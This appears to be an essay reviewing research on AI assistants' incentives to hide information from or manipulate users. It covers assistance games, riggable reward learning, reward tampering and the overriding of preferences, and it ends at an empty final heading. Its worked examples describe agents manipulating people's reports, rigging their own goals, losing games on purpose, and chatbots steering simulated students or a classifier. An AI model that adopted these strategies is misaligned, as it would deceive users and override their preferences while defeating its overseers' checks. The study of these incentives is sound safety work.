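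The proofs all start with an optimal pair in which the assistant interferes, then change the assistant so that it shows the human everything. The human can blur the extra information herself and act exactly as she did before, so the reward stays the same. This works only if she knows how to blur it. When the assistant has private information, she may not know what it would have hidden, so the assistant has to tell her.

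In the cluster example, the obvious solution is for the user and the assistant to communicate openly. Once the user says whether she likes GPUs, the assistant no longer needs a disguise. But the theorem assumes that messages take no time or effort and that each side understands the other. Emmons and colleagues expect neither assumption to hold reliably in practice.

People may also be unable to say what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human can't write down her utility function correctly. Laidlaw and Russell add that people judge options differently when they read a description than when they experience them, so answers to abstract questions can mislead. An assistant that knows this may trust a choice it has staged more than a preference the person states, which would again give it an incentive to stage choices.

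The theorems also establish only that a good solution without interference exists, not that a learning algorithm would find it or choose it over an equally rewarding solution with interference. Finding optimal policies in these games is extremely hard in general, so a real assistant would use approximations. Emmons and colleagues note that the approximations could make interference more or less likely.

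### Hiding how much a choice matters

An assistant may hide something to prevent the human's mistakes even when neither side has private information. Emmons and colleagues model an error-prone human with the Boltzmann rule, which makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × value). The human chooses at random when β is 0 and chooses the best option more reliably as β grows.

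In their example, someone must run a command with one of two flags (settings). One flag is worth nothing, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that shows only which flag is better. With the summary, she expects the better flag to be worth 4, the average of 1 and 7.

With β at 1, the results are:

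| What she reads | Value she sees | Chance of choosing wrongly | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full page, high stakes | 7 | 0.1% | 6.99 |
| Full page, low stakes | 1 | 26.9% | 0.73 |
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 3.93 |

The full page averages 3.86 over the two cases, so the summary is slightly better. When she learns that little is at stake, she chooses carelessly, and this lowers the average more than her extra care raises it when a lot is at stake.

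The effect in this example comes entirely from the Boltzmann rule, under which people make more mistakes when less depends on the answer. Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that the manual page is more complicated and easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include complexity and would give the same result if the full page were one line long.

The man-page result also depends on β. With β at 0.1, the full page yields 2.60 and the summary 2.39, because someone who chooses almost at random benefits greatly from knowing when to try harder. Emmons and colleagues proved in general that extra information never hurts if β is small enough. If β is large enough, information always does some harm when it reveals only how much better the best option is. The harm shrinks towards zero as β grows, since a human who hardly ever errs has little to lose. Laidlaw and Russell criticise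 models of this type because real people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. The man-page result therefore shows that the incentive is possible, but it is weak evidence about how often real users would be better off with less information.

### Choosing among five products

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopping game to measure the trade-off between passing on information and destroying it. Each of five products has a value equal to the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for every product. The assistant sees the second number for some or all of the products, and it can hide products from the human but can't say anything. Its best strategy is to hide the products with the lowest second numbers, counting any it can't see as 0.5.

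The experiment ran 30,000 trials for each setting. When the assistant could see two of its numbers and the human chose almost at random (β = 0.01), it did best by hiding four products, which meant choosing for the human. As the human became more rational, hiding that many lost more reward than it gained. When the assistant could see none of its numbers, every product it hid lowered the reward. Hiding products helped more when the assistant could see more of its numbers.

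The rules are simple enough to calculate the average rewards exactly for a perfectly rational human, who always picks the visible product with the highest number she can see:

| Products hidden | Assistant sees 0 | Assistant sees 2 | Assistant sees 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 1.300 | 1.352 | 1.383 |
| 2 | 1.250 | 1.333 | 1.417 |
| 3 | 1.167 | 1.292 | 1.417 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.208 | 1.333 |

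An assistant that sees two numbers should hide one product, which gains only about 1.4% over hiding nothing. An assistant that sees all five should hide two or three, which gains only about 6%. If the human chooses at random and the assistant sees two numbers, hiding four products raises the average from 1.000 to 1.208, a gain of 21%. In this game, then, the assistant has the most reason to hide products when it considers the human incompetent, and an assistant that underestimates the human would hide too many.

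This is one small game with simulated people. The assistant never needs to learn the human's preferences, so the game has no counterpart to the cluster example. Emmons and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

### A manipulation that loses no information

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) examines assistance games from the point of view of someone who wants to stay in charge. It presents two games in which an assistant manipulates a person's answers and then corrects for the manipulation.

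The person prefers one of three options, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with equal probability. The assistant decides whether to manipulate the person, hears a report of the preference and then picks an option. Without manipulation, the report is accurate. In one of two games, manipulation shifts the report by one, so 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 0. An assistant that expects this can shift the report back. In the other game, manipulation affects the report differently, so the assistant needs a different correction.

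An assistant that leaves the person alone and follows the report earns 2/3 in either game. But its optimal policy is to manipulate the person and then apply the correction for the game it considers more likely, which it expects to earn more than 2/3. If the other game is the real one, it earns −2/3, less than the 0 it would earn by shutting down.

The person loses control even when the correction is right. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants and then does the opposite of what the user says. It shuts down when it should, so it seems to serve the user well. But if the user's values changed so that the user simply wanted it to obey, it would score −1, whereas shutting down would score 0.

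An assistant that knows the shift learns as much from a shifted report as from an honest one. It begins with log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of uncertainty about the preference, and either report removes all of it, because each report still corresponds to exactly one preference. A reward for certainty, entropy reduction or information gain would therefore be the same in both cases. A learner rewarded only for information has no incentive to seek or avoid the manipulation, so any small advantage from some other source would be enough to decide its choice.

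Such a learner would avoid manipulation that destroys information. If manipulation made people who prefer 0 and people who prefer 1 both report "0", the report would provide only 0.92 bits, against 1.58 from an honest one. The assistant also loses information if it is unsure how the manipulation works, and it loses less the better it understands how to manipulate a particular person. An assistant that thinks the two games equally likely gets 0.58 bits from a manipulated report, so it has a clear reason to leave the person alone. At 90% confidence in one game it gets 1.12 bits, and at full confidence it gets all 1.58.

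## Reward functions whose learning the agent can steer

In most assistance games, the assistant can't change the preferences it is supposed to serve. In other setups, the designer writes a rule that turns the information the agent receives into a goal, and the agent pursues that goal while it is still receiving information. If its actions affect that information, the agent can choose its eventual goal to some extent.

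*Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives a small example in which a bot admits users to the private part of a forum. ("Wireheading" means an agent taking control of its own reward.) The bot earns reward for admitting people who have the right to enter, and it checks that right by asking for a password. At first it only learns a fact about each user. But a bot that can write to users could tell them the password while asking for it. Everyone would then pass the check, and the bot would collect reward for admitting them all.

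Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when an agent can do this. They study agents that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same time. The learning process is a rule P(R | h), which gives the probability that R is the right reward function after a complete history h of actions and observations. A policy π is then worth

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R(h)

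where the sums run over histories and reward functions. The agent can raise this value by producing a history that scores well on a given goal. It can also raise it by producing a history that makes an easier goal count.

### A child asks a parent

In their main example, a child can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor, so the child asks one parent, whose answer becomes the child's goal. The child's only decision is which parent to ask. Banking is the easier career, so the child will get a reward of 10 if the goal is banking and 1 if it is medicine.

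Whether this counts as learning depends on what the child already believes about the parents:

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
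| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

A process is uninfluenceable if each possible world has its own correct goal (or its own odds over goals) before the agent does anything, and learning consists of working out which world the agent is in. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | w) P(w | h)

where w ranges over the possible worlds. An early definition in *uninfluenceable agents* similarly requires the outcome to depend only on an outside fact that the agent can't control. When the parents agree, that fact is the career they agree on, and asking either of them reveals it.

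A process is unriggable if the goal the agent expects to end up with, averaged over everything it might hear, is the same whatever policy it follows, and riggable otherwise. *Learning and manipulating learning* connects this to the rule that a Bayesian's beliefs can't shift on average, which is also why every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. In the bottom row of the table, the average goal is pure banking if the child asks the mother and pure medicine if the child asks the father. The child already knows what each parent will answer, so it learns nothing by asking and chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask.

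In the middle row, the odds are even whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. The child can still influence it, because the worlds cannot all have a correct goal. Suppose they did, and consider the world where the mother says banker and the father says doctor. A child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking without knowing what the father would say, so banking must be correct in every world where she says banker, including this one. But a child who asked the father would become certain of medicine, so medicine would have to be correct in this world too, which is a contradiction.

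### Flipping the goal without changing the odds

Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show why unriggability isn't enough. A coin decides whether an agent will play white or black, and the agent earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the coin lands, the agent can flip a switch that swaps the two reward functions without affecting which side it will play. If it does, it will earn its reward as white when white fails to win, or as black when white wins.

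Each reward function has a 50% chance with or without the switch, so the process is unriggable. But losing is far easier than winning, so the agent flips the switch and then loses on purpose. An agent that would have won half its games raises its average reward from 0.5 to nearly 1.

Rewards for learning can't detect the flip either, because the coin removes one bit of uncertainty about the reward function in both cases.

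Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly over a larger set of worlds, that gives the same average goal after every history, so the two have the same best policies.

The matching process can assign goals that no designer would have picked, even though the child behaves like someone learning a fact. In the middle row of the table, the world where both parents say banker gets a goal of 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward. The worlds where the parents disagree get half of each reward. After the mother says banker, one world of each kind remains, and their goals average to exactly the banker reward.

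The match is also fragile. According to *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, an unriggable process that the agent can influence may become riggable when the agent receives extra information, even if the information is true. For example, a neighbour might tell the child that the mother favours banking and the father medicine. This moves the child from the middle row of the table to the bottom row, where the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask. If the parents always agree, no neighbour can have this effect. An agent rewarded for gathering information has an extra reason to seek out information like the neighbour's.

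### Giving up reward for certain

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose a result that is worse under every reward function it is considering. Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother loses the child 1 point whatever the goal turns out to be. The child asks the mother because that scores 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father scores only 1. Yet asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 under the banker reward alone, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor reward alone.

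Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. One policy does this relative to another if each of its possible outcomes scores worse than every possible outcome of the other, on every reward function the process might select. They proved that the best policy under an unriggable process never does this, and that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy do it. A relabelling keeps the rule that turns evidence into goals but changes what each goal rewards, in a way that preserves weighted averages.

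The theorem allows for riggable agents that sacrifice no reward. If there is no penalty for asking the mother, for example, the child in the bottom row loses nothing. But the learning process itself doesn't prevent the sacrifice. Whether it happens depends on the particular rewards, and a designer who needs the agent to learn those rewards doesn't yet know what they are.

### A robot with two parents

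Armstrong and colleagues then trained a simulated robot on a version of the career question in a four-by-three grid. From the robot's starting point, the father is one square west, the mother two squares east, a pile of money one square north, and a stethoscope one square south. The money is worth 10 under the banker reward, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward, and every step reduces the reward by 0.1.

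The first parent the robot asks determines its goal. If it asks neither, the learning process gives the two rewards equal weight, which makes the money worth 5. Armstrong and colleagues treat the mother's answer as the correct one. They compared this standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose goal is the one the mother would give if asked. Both used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action leads to.

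| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Score by its own process | True score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, then obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
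| Both banker or both doctor, equally likely | Asks the father, then obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the standard agent has trained where the mother always says "banker", so it has nothing to learn by asking her. But its goal becomes banking only once it hears her say so. It therefore makes a five-step trip to ask her and loses 0.5 in reward, while the counterfactual agent walks straight to the money and loses 0.1. Skipping the question would have earned the standard agent 0.4 more under either reward function, so it is also giving up reward for certain.

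When both parents say doctor, asking the father and fetching the stethoscope would earn 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Taking the money while officially undecided earns half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step, which is 4.9. The agent avoids asking because it can predict the answer. Judged by the mother's answer, it ends up with −0.1, because the reward function for "doctor" gives no value to money.

In the third row, the agent asks the father because he is closer, which saves two steps. When the parents agree, asking him does no harm, and the agent averages 5.2. When they disagree, it pursues the wrong career and scores −0.3. Its true average is 2.45, less than half the value calculated using its own process.

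These values follow from arithmetic, so the 1,000 training runs mainly confirm that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the predicted policies. The true scores also depend on counting the mother as right. The experiment shows that the agent chooses its source by convenience, but the convenient choice would have been correct if the father had been the authority.

### Paying the robot to ask

A natural response to the refusal is to reward the robot for becoming less uncertain about its goal. The figures above show how large such a reward would have to be. Before asking, the process splits the goal evenly, which is one bit of uncertainty. Either parent's answer removes it. If the designer pays a bonus of β per bit, then in the case where both parents say doctor the robot's options are worth:

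- asking the father and fetching the stethoscope: 0.7 + β
- taking the money without asking: 4.9

The robot therefore asks only if the bonus is above 4.2. This threshold depends on how much the wrong goal is worth. If the money were worth 100 instead of 10, the bonus would have to exceed 49.2.

A large enough bonus raises the true score from −0.1 to 0.7. But the robot already knows what both parents will say, so the designer is giving it a reward of 4.2 for an answer that contains no information. The same bonus would reward the pointless walk to the mother in the top row of the table. A bonus for real information gain, calculated from what the robot can predict about the parents' answers, would be zero in both situations, so it would not change the refusal, however large the designer made β.

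The bonus also doesn't correct the robot's choice of which parent to ask. When all four combinations are equally likely, asking the father is worth 5.2 + β and asking the mother 5.0 + β, so no value of β makes the robot walk the extra distance to the mother. A bonus of slightly more than 0.2 for information about the mother's answer alone would be enough. But a designer who can write that bonus already knows whose answer counts, and could build this into the learning rule instead.

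In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) discuss a different repair, which is to forbid policies that shift the agent's beliefs about its goal in a predictable direction. A policy passes their test if the belief the agent expects to have later equals the belief it has now. The chess agent's switch would pass, because the odds stay at 50%.

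The test gives the wrong result for the refusing robot. Asking would predictably move the chance of banking from 50% to zero, so asking fails the test and taking the money passes. Everitt and Hutter recognise that the test can go wrong when the agent can predict what it will learn. They suggest comparing the agent's expected belief with the belief it would expect under a default policy. If the default is to ask the mother, asking passes and refusing fails.

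### What would have been written

A default policy can also define the goal itself. Everitt and Hutter explain why this helps by comparing three ways an agent can judge its plans when more evidence about its goal is still to come.

If the agent uses only the evidence it has so far, corrupting later evidence gains it nothing directly, but it also has no reason to seek any. The robot on the grid would treat its goal as evenly split and head for the money in all four situations. Everitt and Hutter add that such an agent might steal even though it knows people object, because nobody has yet given it the evidence that would change its reward. An agent that foresees its goal changing may also try to stop the new evidence from arriving.

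Alternatively, the agent can judge a plan by the goal it will have after seeing the evidence, as the standard robot does. It then takes into account what it knows about future corrections, but it can also plan to arrange convenient evidence for itself.

The counterfactual construction instead evaluates a plan using the evidence that would have arrived if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate it with an envelope. If the agent's goal is whatever somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it has to find out what was written. If its goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can set the goal by writing the message itself. If its goal is whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can still put a message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that message about what would otherwise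 have been there.

The construction works for any learning process. For each possible world w, the designer imagines the default policy running there and applies the original learning rule to the histories it would produce:

P(R | w) = Σ P(h | default, w) P(R | h)

This assigns each world a goal before the agent acts, so the new process is uninfluenceable by definition. The agent's actual actions can only help it learn which world it is in.

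The music assistant's goal might be to serve the taste its user would have had if the assistant had been switched off. Playing jazz for a month can't change that hypothetical taste, so converting the user to jazz no longer makes the goal easier to achieve.

### Difficulties with the default

The construction depends heavily on the default policy. In the gridworld, the default was to walk east to the mother, which made her the authority; a default of walking west would have made the father the authority. If the default had been to stay switched off, the robot would never have asked anyone, and the learning rule would have produced an evenly split goal in every world. The robot would then take the money even when both parents say doctor. The envelope example avoids this problem because someone else will write in the envelope.

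Everitt and Hutter raise the same concern. The agent can't get a particular kind of guidance by asking for it. It gets that guidance only if the default policy would have led to a situation where people provide it. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking policy might be a good default. The agent would only imagine that policy's experiments, so nobody would have to undergo them. But the agent's goal would then come from what people would say after such experiments, and these could involve provoking and deceiving people, since a knowledge-seeking agent has reasons to do both.

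Instead of using the counterfactual construction, an agent can treat the intended reward function as an unknown fact and learn about it by Bayes' rule, as in assistance games. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this direct learning and compares the two. A direct learner needs a model of how people's feedback depends on what they want. The designer has to specify this model, because the agent never observes what people want and so can't learn the model from data. If the model assumes that people make only random errors, the agent may misread feedback that it has corrupted. The counterfactual approach avoids this problem if the agent can learn how feedback arises and if feedback would arise in the same way under the default policy. Both approaches can require a lot of computation.

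Counterfactual agents and direct learners can also ignore real corrections. Suppose a user tells the music assistant to stop playing jazz at breakfast. If the assistant had been switched off, there would have been no jazz and no complaint, so a counterfactual agent may treat the complaint as irrelevant. A direct learner may also dismiss the complaint if its model wrongly implies that the complaint is uninformative.

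Neither approach removes the incentive to press people for answers, though uninfluenceable learning does prevent an agent from choosing what the answer will be. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* shows that, under certain assumptions, agents using either approach would affect the feedback only to make it more informative. One assumption is that the feedback affects the world only through the agent's own actions. The paper warns that wanting more informative feedback could still lead an agent to interrogate its user forcefully.

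Being uninfluenceable also doesn't guarantee that an agent has a good goal. An agent that finds out what the mother wants and does the opposite is uninfluenceable, and so is one that never learns anything. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer has to settle a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

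*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests a compromise for this last problem. The agent would plan as though its current learning process were permanent, so it would have no reason to resist changes to that process. If the uninfluenceable process caused problems, the agent's users could replace it.

A further difficulty is that people's preferences change for good reasons as well as bad ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines an objective that is close to the counterfactual construction and scores each moment by the preferences the person would have had at that moment if the AI had done nothing. The AI therefore gets no credit for helping someone develop better preferences than they would have reached alone, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist.

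The objective can still reward harmful influence, as Carroll, Foote and their co-authors show with the example of Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he doesn't pursue it. His assistant could motivate him to, and he would then find that he dislikes the life. The objective uses the preferences Derek would have had without the assistant, and these include his ambition, so it rewards the assistant for turning him into a poet and keeping him one. The assistant can't change those preferences, but it can still influence Derek to satisfy them. Carroll, Foote and their co-authors compare eight such objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

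### Whether the agent overrode a preference

If an agent is left to learn freely, checking a person's behaviour afterwards can't settle whether the agent has tampered with them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is true even for an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. Suppose someone chooses folk when left alone, and jazz after a month-long campaign by the music assistant. At least three descriptions fit:

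| What the person wants | How the person acts after the campaign |
|---|---|
| Folk if left alone, jazz after a campaign | Rationally |
| Folk if left alone, jazz after a campaign | Under the assistant's control, which happens to produce what the person wants |
| Folk in both cases | Under the assistant's control |

All three descriptions predict the same choices in every situation, so observing more of the user's choices can't show which one is correct. The assistant has served the user well if the top description is correct, but has overridden the user's preference if the bottom one is.

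Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a description in which the person wants nothing and just acts this way is about as simple as any that fits, and so is one in which the person is rational and wants to do exactly what they do. They also show that for any description, there is an almost equally simple one in which the person wants the exact opposite and is systematically bad at getting it.

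Their poker example illustrates the mirror image. Alice, who holds a very strong hand, calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she is likely to win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think his hand is even better because he seems confident. Her call fits both motives. The steps of her reasoning would distinguish them, but to identify those steps in a real person, an observer would first have to know what the signals in the brain mean.

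People often agree when they judge one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what behaviour is reasonable, and that a machine would need such assumptions too. The counterfactual construction supplies one by assuming that what a person really wants is what they would have wanted without the agent.

Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding relative to the reward function an observer has settled on for a person. An agent overrides that person's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour does much worse, by that reward function, than it could have. This measure has no natural zero. An agent that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational also leaves them doing worse than they could, so the definition counts that as overriding too.

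An agent may also gain by overriding people when it thinks the convenient description is probably false. Suppose the music assistant assigns a 1% probability to the description in which the campaign changes what the user wants. Left alone, the user gets 0.5 from folk. After the campaign, the user gets 1 from jazz if that description is true and 0.498 if it is false. The campaign is then worth 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.498 = 0.503, slightly more than leaving the user alone. The assistant can also choose which taste to instil, so it can look for one that is very easy to satisfy and that still serves the original taste nearly as well.

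The incentive is stronger if the person isn't fully rational, and no one is. The agent could then gain by taking over the person's decisions and pursuing the person's own goals more efficiently. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their definitions don't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, which are the usual reasons for objecting to such a takeover.

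## Chatbots rewarded for learning about their users

An observer who sees only a person's choices can't tell whether an agent has served that person's preferences or overridden them. Researchers can tell with a simulated user, because they write down the user's preference before the conversation begins. Researchers can therefore check the language model that Wan and colleagues trained to teach simulated students in a way that they can't check a real tutor.

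The training uses four language models. One plays the teacher and is the only one being trained. Another plays a student who prefers to learn either through stories or through hands-on activities. The third, a reward model, scores the conversation once, when it is finished. The fourth, a classifier built on Google's Gemma 7B, estimates the probability of each learning style from the conversation after every turn. Wan and colleagues treat these probabilities as the belief about the student and use them to calculate the extra reward.

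The reward depends on the classifier's belief, so what the teacher has worked out about the student doesn't count. Even after reading a student's plain request for stories, a teacher may get more reward by making the classifier sure of something else.

The researchers compared six ways of turning the belief into a reward. Certainty, entropy drop and information gain (the KL divergence between successive beliefs) depend only on how the classifier's belief looks or moves, so Wan and colleagues call them "ungrounded". The other three require the trainer to know the student's true style:

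- Accuracy: the probability the new belief gives to that style.
- Accuracy gain: the rise in that probability over the turn.
- Log-accuracy gain: the rise in its logarithm.

### One lesson for every student

To test the teachers, Wan and colleagues had Gemini, another language model, compare each teacher's conversations with those of a baseline teacher trained on the outside reward alone. Gemini judged which conversation suited the student's style better and, in a separate comparison, which was better overall. A win rate of 50% means the extra reward made no difference on average.

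The paper exists in two versions with different results. These are the personalisation results from the revision of July 2025, which Wan and colleagues later published at the NeurIPS conference:

| Reward | Wins over the baseline | One student type | The other type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Entropy drop | 48.1% | 0% | 96% |
| Information gain | 7.0% | | |
| Accuracy | 92.1% | | |
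| Log-accuracy gain | 76.0% | | |

The certainty reward produced a teacher that won every comparison with one kind of student and lost every comparison with the other. A reader who saw only the averages would conclude that the reward had no effect. In the first version of the paper, the split was almost the same, at 0.5% and 96%.

Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and put it down to the teacher's attempt to convince the classifier.

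This example, with invented numbers, shows why steering earns more reward. Suppose the two types of student are equally common and the classifier starts at 50:50. An honest teacher finds out what each student likes, and the classifier ends up 90% sure of the right answer. A steering teacher gives everyone hands-on work, and the classifier ends up 99% sure that each student likes it.

| Teacher | Entropy drop (bits) | Average accuracy | Average log-accuracy gain (bits) |
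|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Steering | 0.92 | 0.50 | −2.33 |

The entropy reward favours the steering teacher by a wide margin. Under the accuracy reward, steering does no better than leaving the classifier at 50:50. Under the logarithmic reward, it does far worse, because being 99% sure of the wrong style lowers the score much more than being 99% sure of the right one raises it.

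### What changed between the versions

The split by student type survived the revision, but two other findings did not.

In the first version, the entropy-trained teacher beat the baseline in 64.75% of comparisons of overall conversation quality, so the training would have looked successful by that score alone. In the revised version, an entropy-trained teacher won 26.6% of the quality comparisons, and the teacher trained on entropy drops won 34.8%. These scores would show that there was a problem, but not that it affected only one kind of student.

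The results for the information-gain reward changed even more. In the first version, it was among the successful rewards, along with the accuracy-based ones, and the group's average win rates reached about 75%. In the revision, it won 7% of comparisons, by far the worst result.

One possible explanation is that the formula rewards any change in the belief, in either direction. A teacher that moves the classifier from 90:10 for stories to 90:10 for hands-on work gets 2.54 bits, the same as for the swing from jazz to folk, and can get them again by moving it back on the next turn. A lesson that kept switching between styles would suit neither student. This mechanism is a guess, and since the same formula did well in one version and badly in the other, neither result is strong evidence for or against information-gain rewards in general.

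Rewards that gave full credit at every turn also made the conversations longer. Once the classifier is 95% sure of the true style, each further turn adds 0.95 under the accuracy reward, so a teacher that takes twelve such turns instead of six doubles its total from 5.7 to 11.4 without learning anything more. The rewards based on differences lowered conversation quality less. Log-accuracy gain was the only one Wan and colleagues singled out as significantly better than the baseline on quality, while plain accuracy had the highest win rate on personalisation. A designer choosing between them has to decide how much padding to accept for better personalisation.

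### Who was being steered

In one transcript from the first version, a student asks for stories, but the teacher leads them into hands-on work, and the student ends up agreeing that it suits them. This looks like the music assistant's month of jazz happening in a few minutes, though at least three other explanations could account for all or part of it.

The outside reward may be the cause, because the reward model that scored each finished lesson did not include the student's preferred style and so never penalised the wrong one. Wan and colleagues report that even the baseline teacher, which had no belief reward, drifted into a blend they call "role-playing video", which is neither of the true styles but earned a spuriously high score. A teacher that gives everyone hands-on work, compared with one that gives everyone this blend, might well win every time with one group of students and lose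 every time with the other.

The outside reward can't be the full explanation, though, because the baseline had the same outside reward and settled on something else. An entropy reward favours a lesson that the classifier can assign to one of its two categories with high confidence, and a blend presumably lowers that confidence.

In a second task, the model acts as a health adviser that asks the user questions and then recommends an exercise strategy. It earns the outside reward only if the recommendation matches the one that suits the user's profile. The model succeeded 54% of the time before reinforcement learning and 68.5% after training on the outside reward alone. The best belief reward raised this to 87.5%, and according to Wan and colleagues, the entropy-based rewards did nearly as well, at 82% to 84%. So a reward for certainty can work as intended when the outside reward depends on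 the truth about the user. Steering the user or the classifier toward a convenient type would have gained the adviser little, because the recommendation would then have been wrong. The two tasks differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the outside reward as the cause, but it is strong evidence that the entropy reward leads to manipulation only when the outside reward doesn't depend on the truth about the user.

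Another possibility is that the teacher steered only the classifier, whose input includes the teacher's half of the conversation. If the teacher talks about building and measuring things for ten turns, the classifier might label the student as someone who likes those things. In a transcript from the revised paper, a teacher trained on entropy drops goes further and writes lines for the student, which a classifier could mistakenly count as the student's own. If only the classifier was steered, its belief about the student is wrong, and the student's taste need not have changed.

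Another possible explanation is that the simulated student was too easily persuaded. A language model playing a student can accept a suggestion because agreement is a likely continuation of the conversation, whereas a real twelve-year-old who wanted a story might be less willing to agree. The simulated student's preference is also only an instruction in a prompt, and the next conversation starts from the same instruction, so nothing the teacher does can change the preference permanently.

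Wan and colleagues describe the behaviour both as convincing the classifier that the user belongs to a type and as convincing a "user model" to adopt preferences that are easier to cater to. The experiment doesn't separate the two, and both would earn the same reward. Hiding the teacher's lines from the classifier would help to separate them, since any remaining certainty would have to come from what the student said. The distinction matters for predicting what would happen with people. A teacher that had learned to persuade students would change its human students, while one that had learned to fool the classifier would ignore them.

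All of this applies only weakly to the accuracy rewards, which scored the teacher against the student's style as written down in advance. If the teacher talks a story-lover into hands-on work, the label is still "stories", so the reward falls. But this requires knowing the correct label. A simulated student comes with one, whereas a company training on conversations with its customers would have to get it from the customers, who may be unsure themselves or may already have been influenced. In practice, using an accuracy reward means training on simulated users and hoping that the chatbot behaves the same way with real ones.

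### Rewarding replies that change the next action

*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids labels for the user by measuring how the agent's own behaviour changes after the user answers a question. A user who writes "book me a flight next week", for example, has left out the day, the airport and the budget. If the agent asks about one of these and gets a useful answer, it should act differently afterwards.

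After the agent asks and the user replies, the agent produces its next action as usual. The method then runs the same action through the model again with the user's reply replaced by the words "No information found". The reward for the question is

r = average over the action's tokens of [log p(token | reply) − log p(token | placeholder)]

Suppose the reply is "Tuesday" and the agent searches for flights on Tuesday. The agent is nearly certain to write "Tuesday" after seeing the reply, but without it would have been equally likely to pick any of the seven days. That token therefore contributes about ln 7, or 1.95 nats. If the search command has ten tokens and the other nine would have been the same without the reply, the reward averages out to 0.195.

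Kong and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals the mutual information between the user's reply and the agent's next action. Their proof replaces the placeholder with an average over all the replies the user might have given, and it leaves out the averaging over tokens. With the placeholder itself, the standard algebra gives an extra term:

expected reward = I(reply; next action) + D(average behaviour after a reply ‖ behaviour after the placeholder)

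If every user says yes to a question like "Shall I go ahead?", the answer carries no information and the first term is zero. But the question still earns some reward, because an agent that reads "yes" will act differently from one that reads "No information found". Kong and colleagues found their method robust to different placeholders, which suggests the exact wording matters little, but changing the placeholder doesn't remove this extra term.

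They also prove that an agent can't succeed without information. If the user has one of M equally likely intents and the agent is to identify it with an error rate of at most δ, the rewards must add up to at least

ln M − h(δ) − δ ln(M − 1)

where h(δ) is the entropy of a δ to 1 − δ split, in nats. For ten intents and a 10% error rate this comes to 1.76 nats. The theorem assumes that the intent stays put. An agent that could persuade all its users to want the same flight would succeed every time with no information at all.

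InfoPO adds this reward to the ordinary reward for completing the task, with a weight that varies. The agent attempts each task five times. If the attempts score very differently, the task reward already shows which ones to imitate, and the weight on information shrinks. If they all score the same, the task reward doesn't distinguish between them, and the weight rises to its maximum, which works out to 0.25 on one benchmark and 0.05 on another. Early in training, between 31% and 81% of the groups of five attempts have identical scores, depending on the model and benchmark.

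Kong and colleagues tested two small models on tasks such as travel planning, collaborative programming and customer service. These are the average scores:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Information reward only | 0.312 | 0.319 |
| Best earlier method | 0.410 | 0.416 |
| Both rewards, no varying weight | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| Full InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 |

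When trained with the information reward alone, one model improved a little and the other did slightly worse than with no training. Like the results from the exercise task, this suggests that a reward for learning helps when added to a task reward that depends on the user's real goal, but does little by itself.

### The test for vague questions

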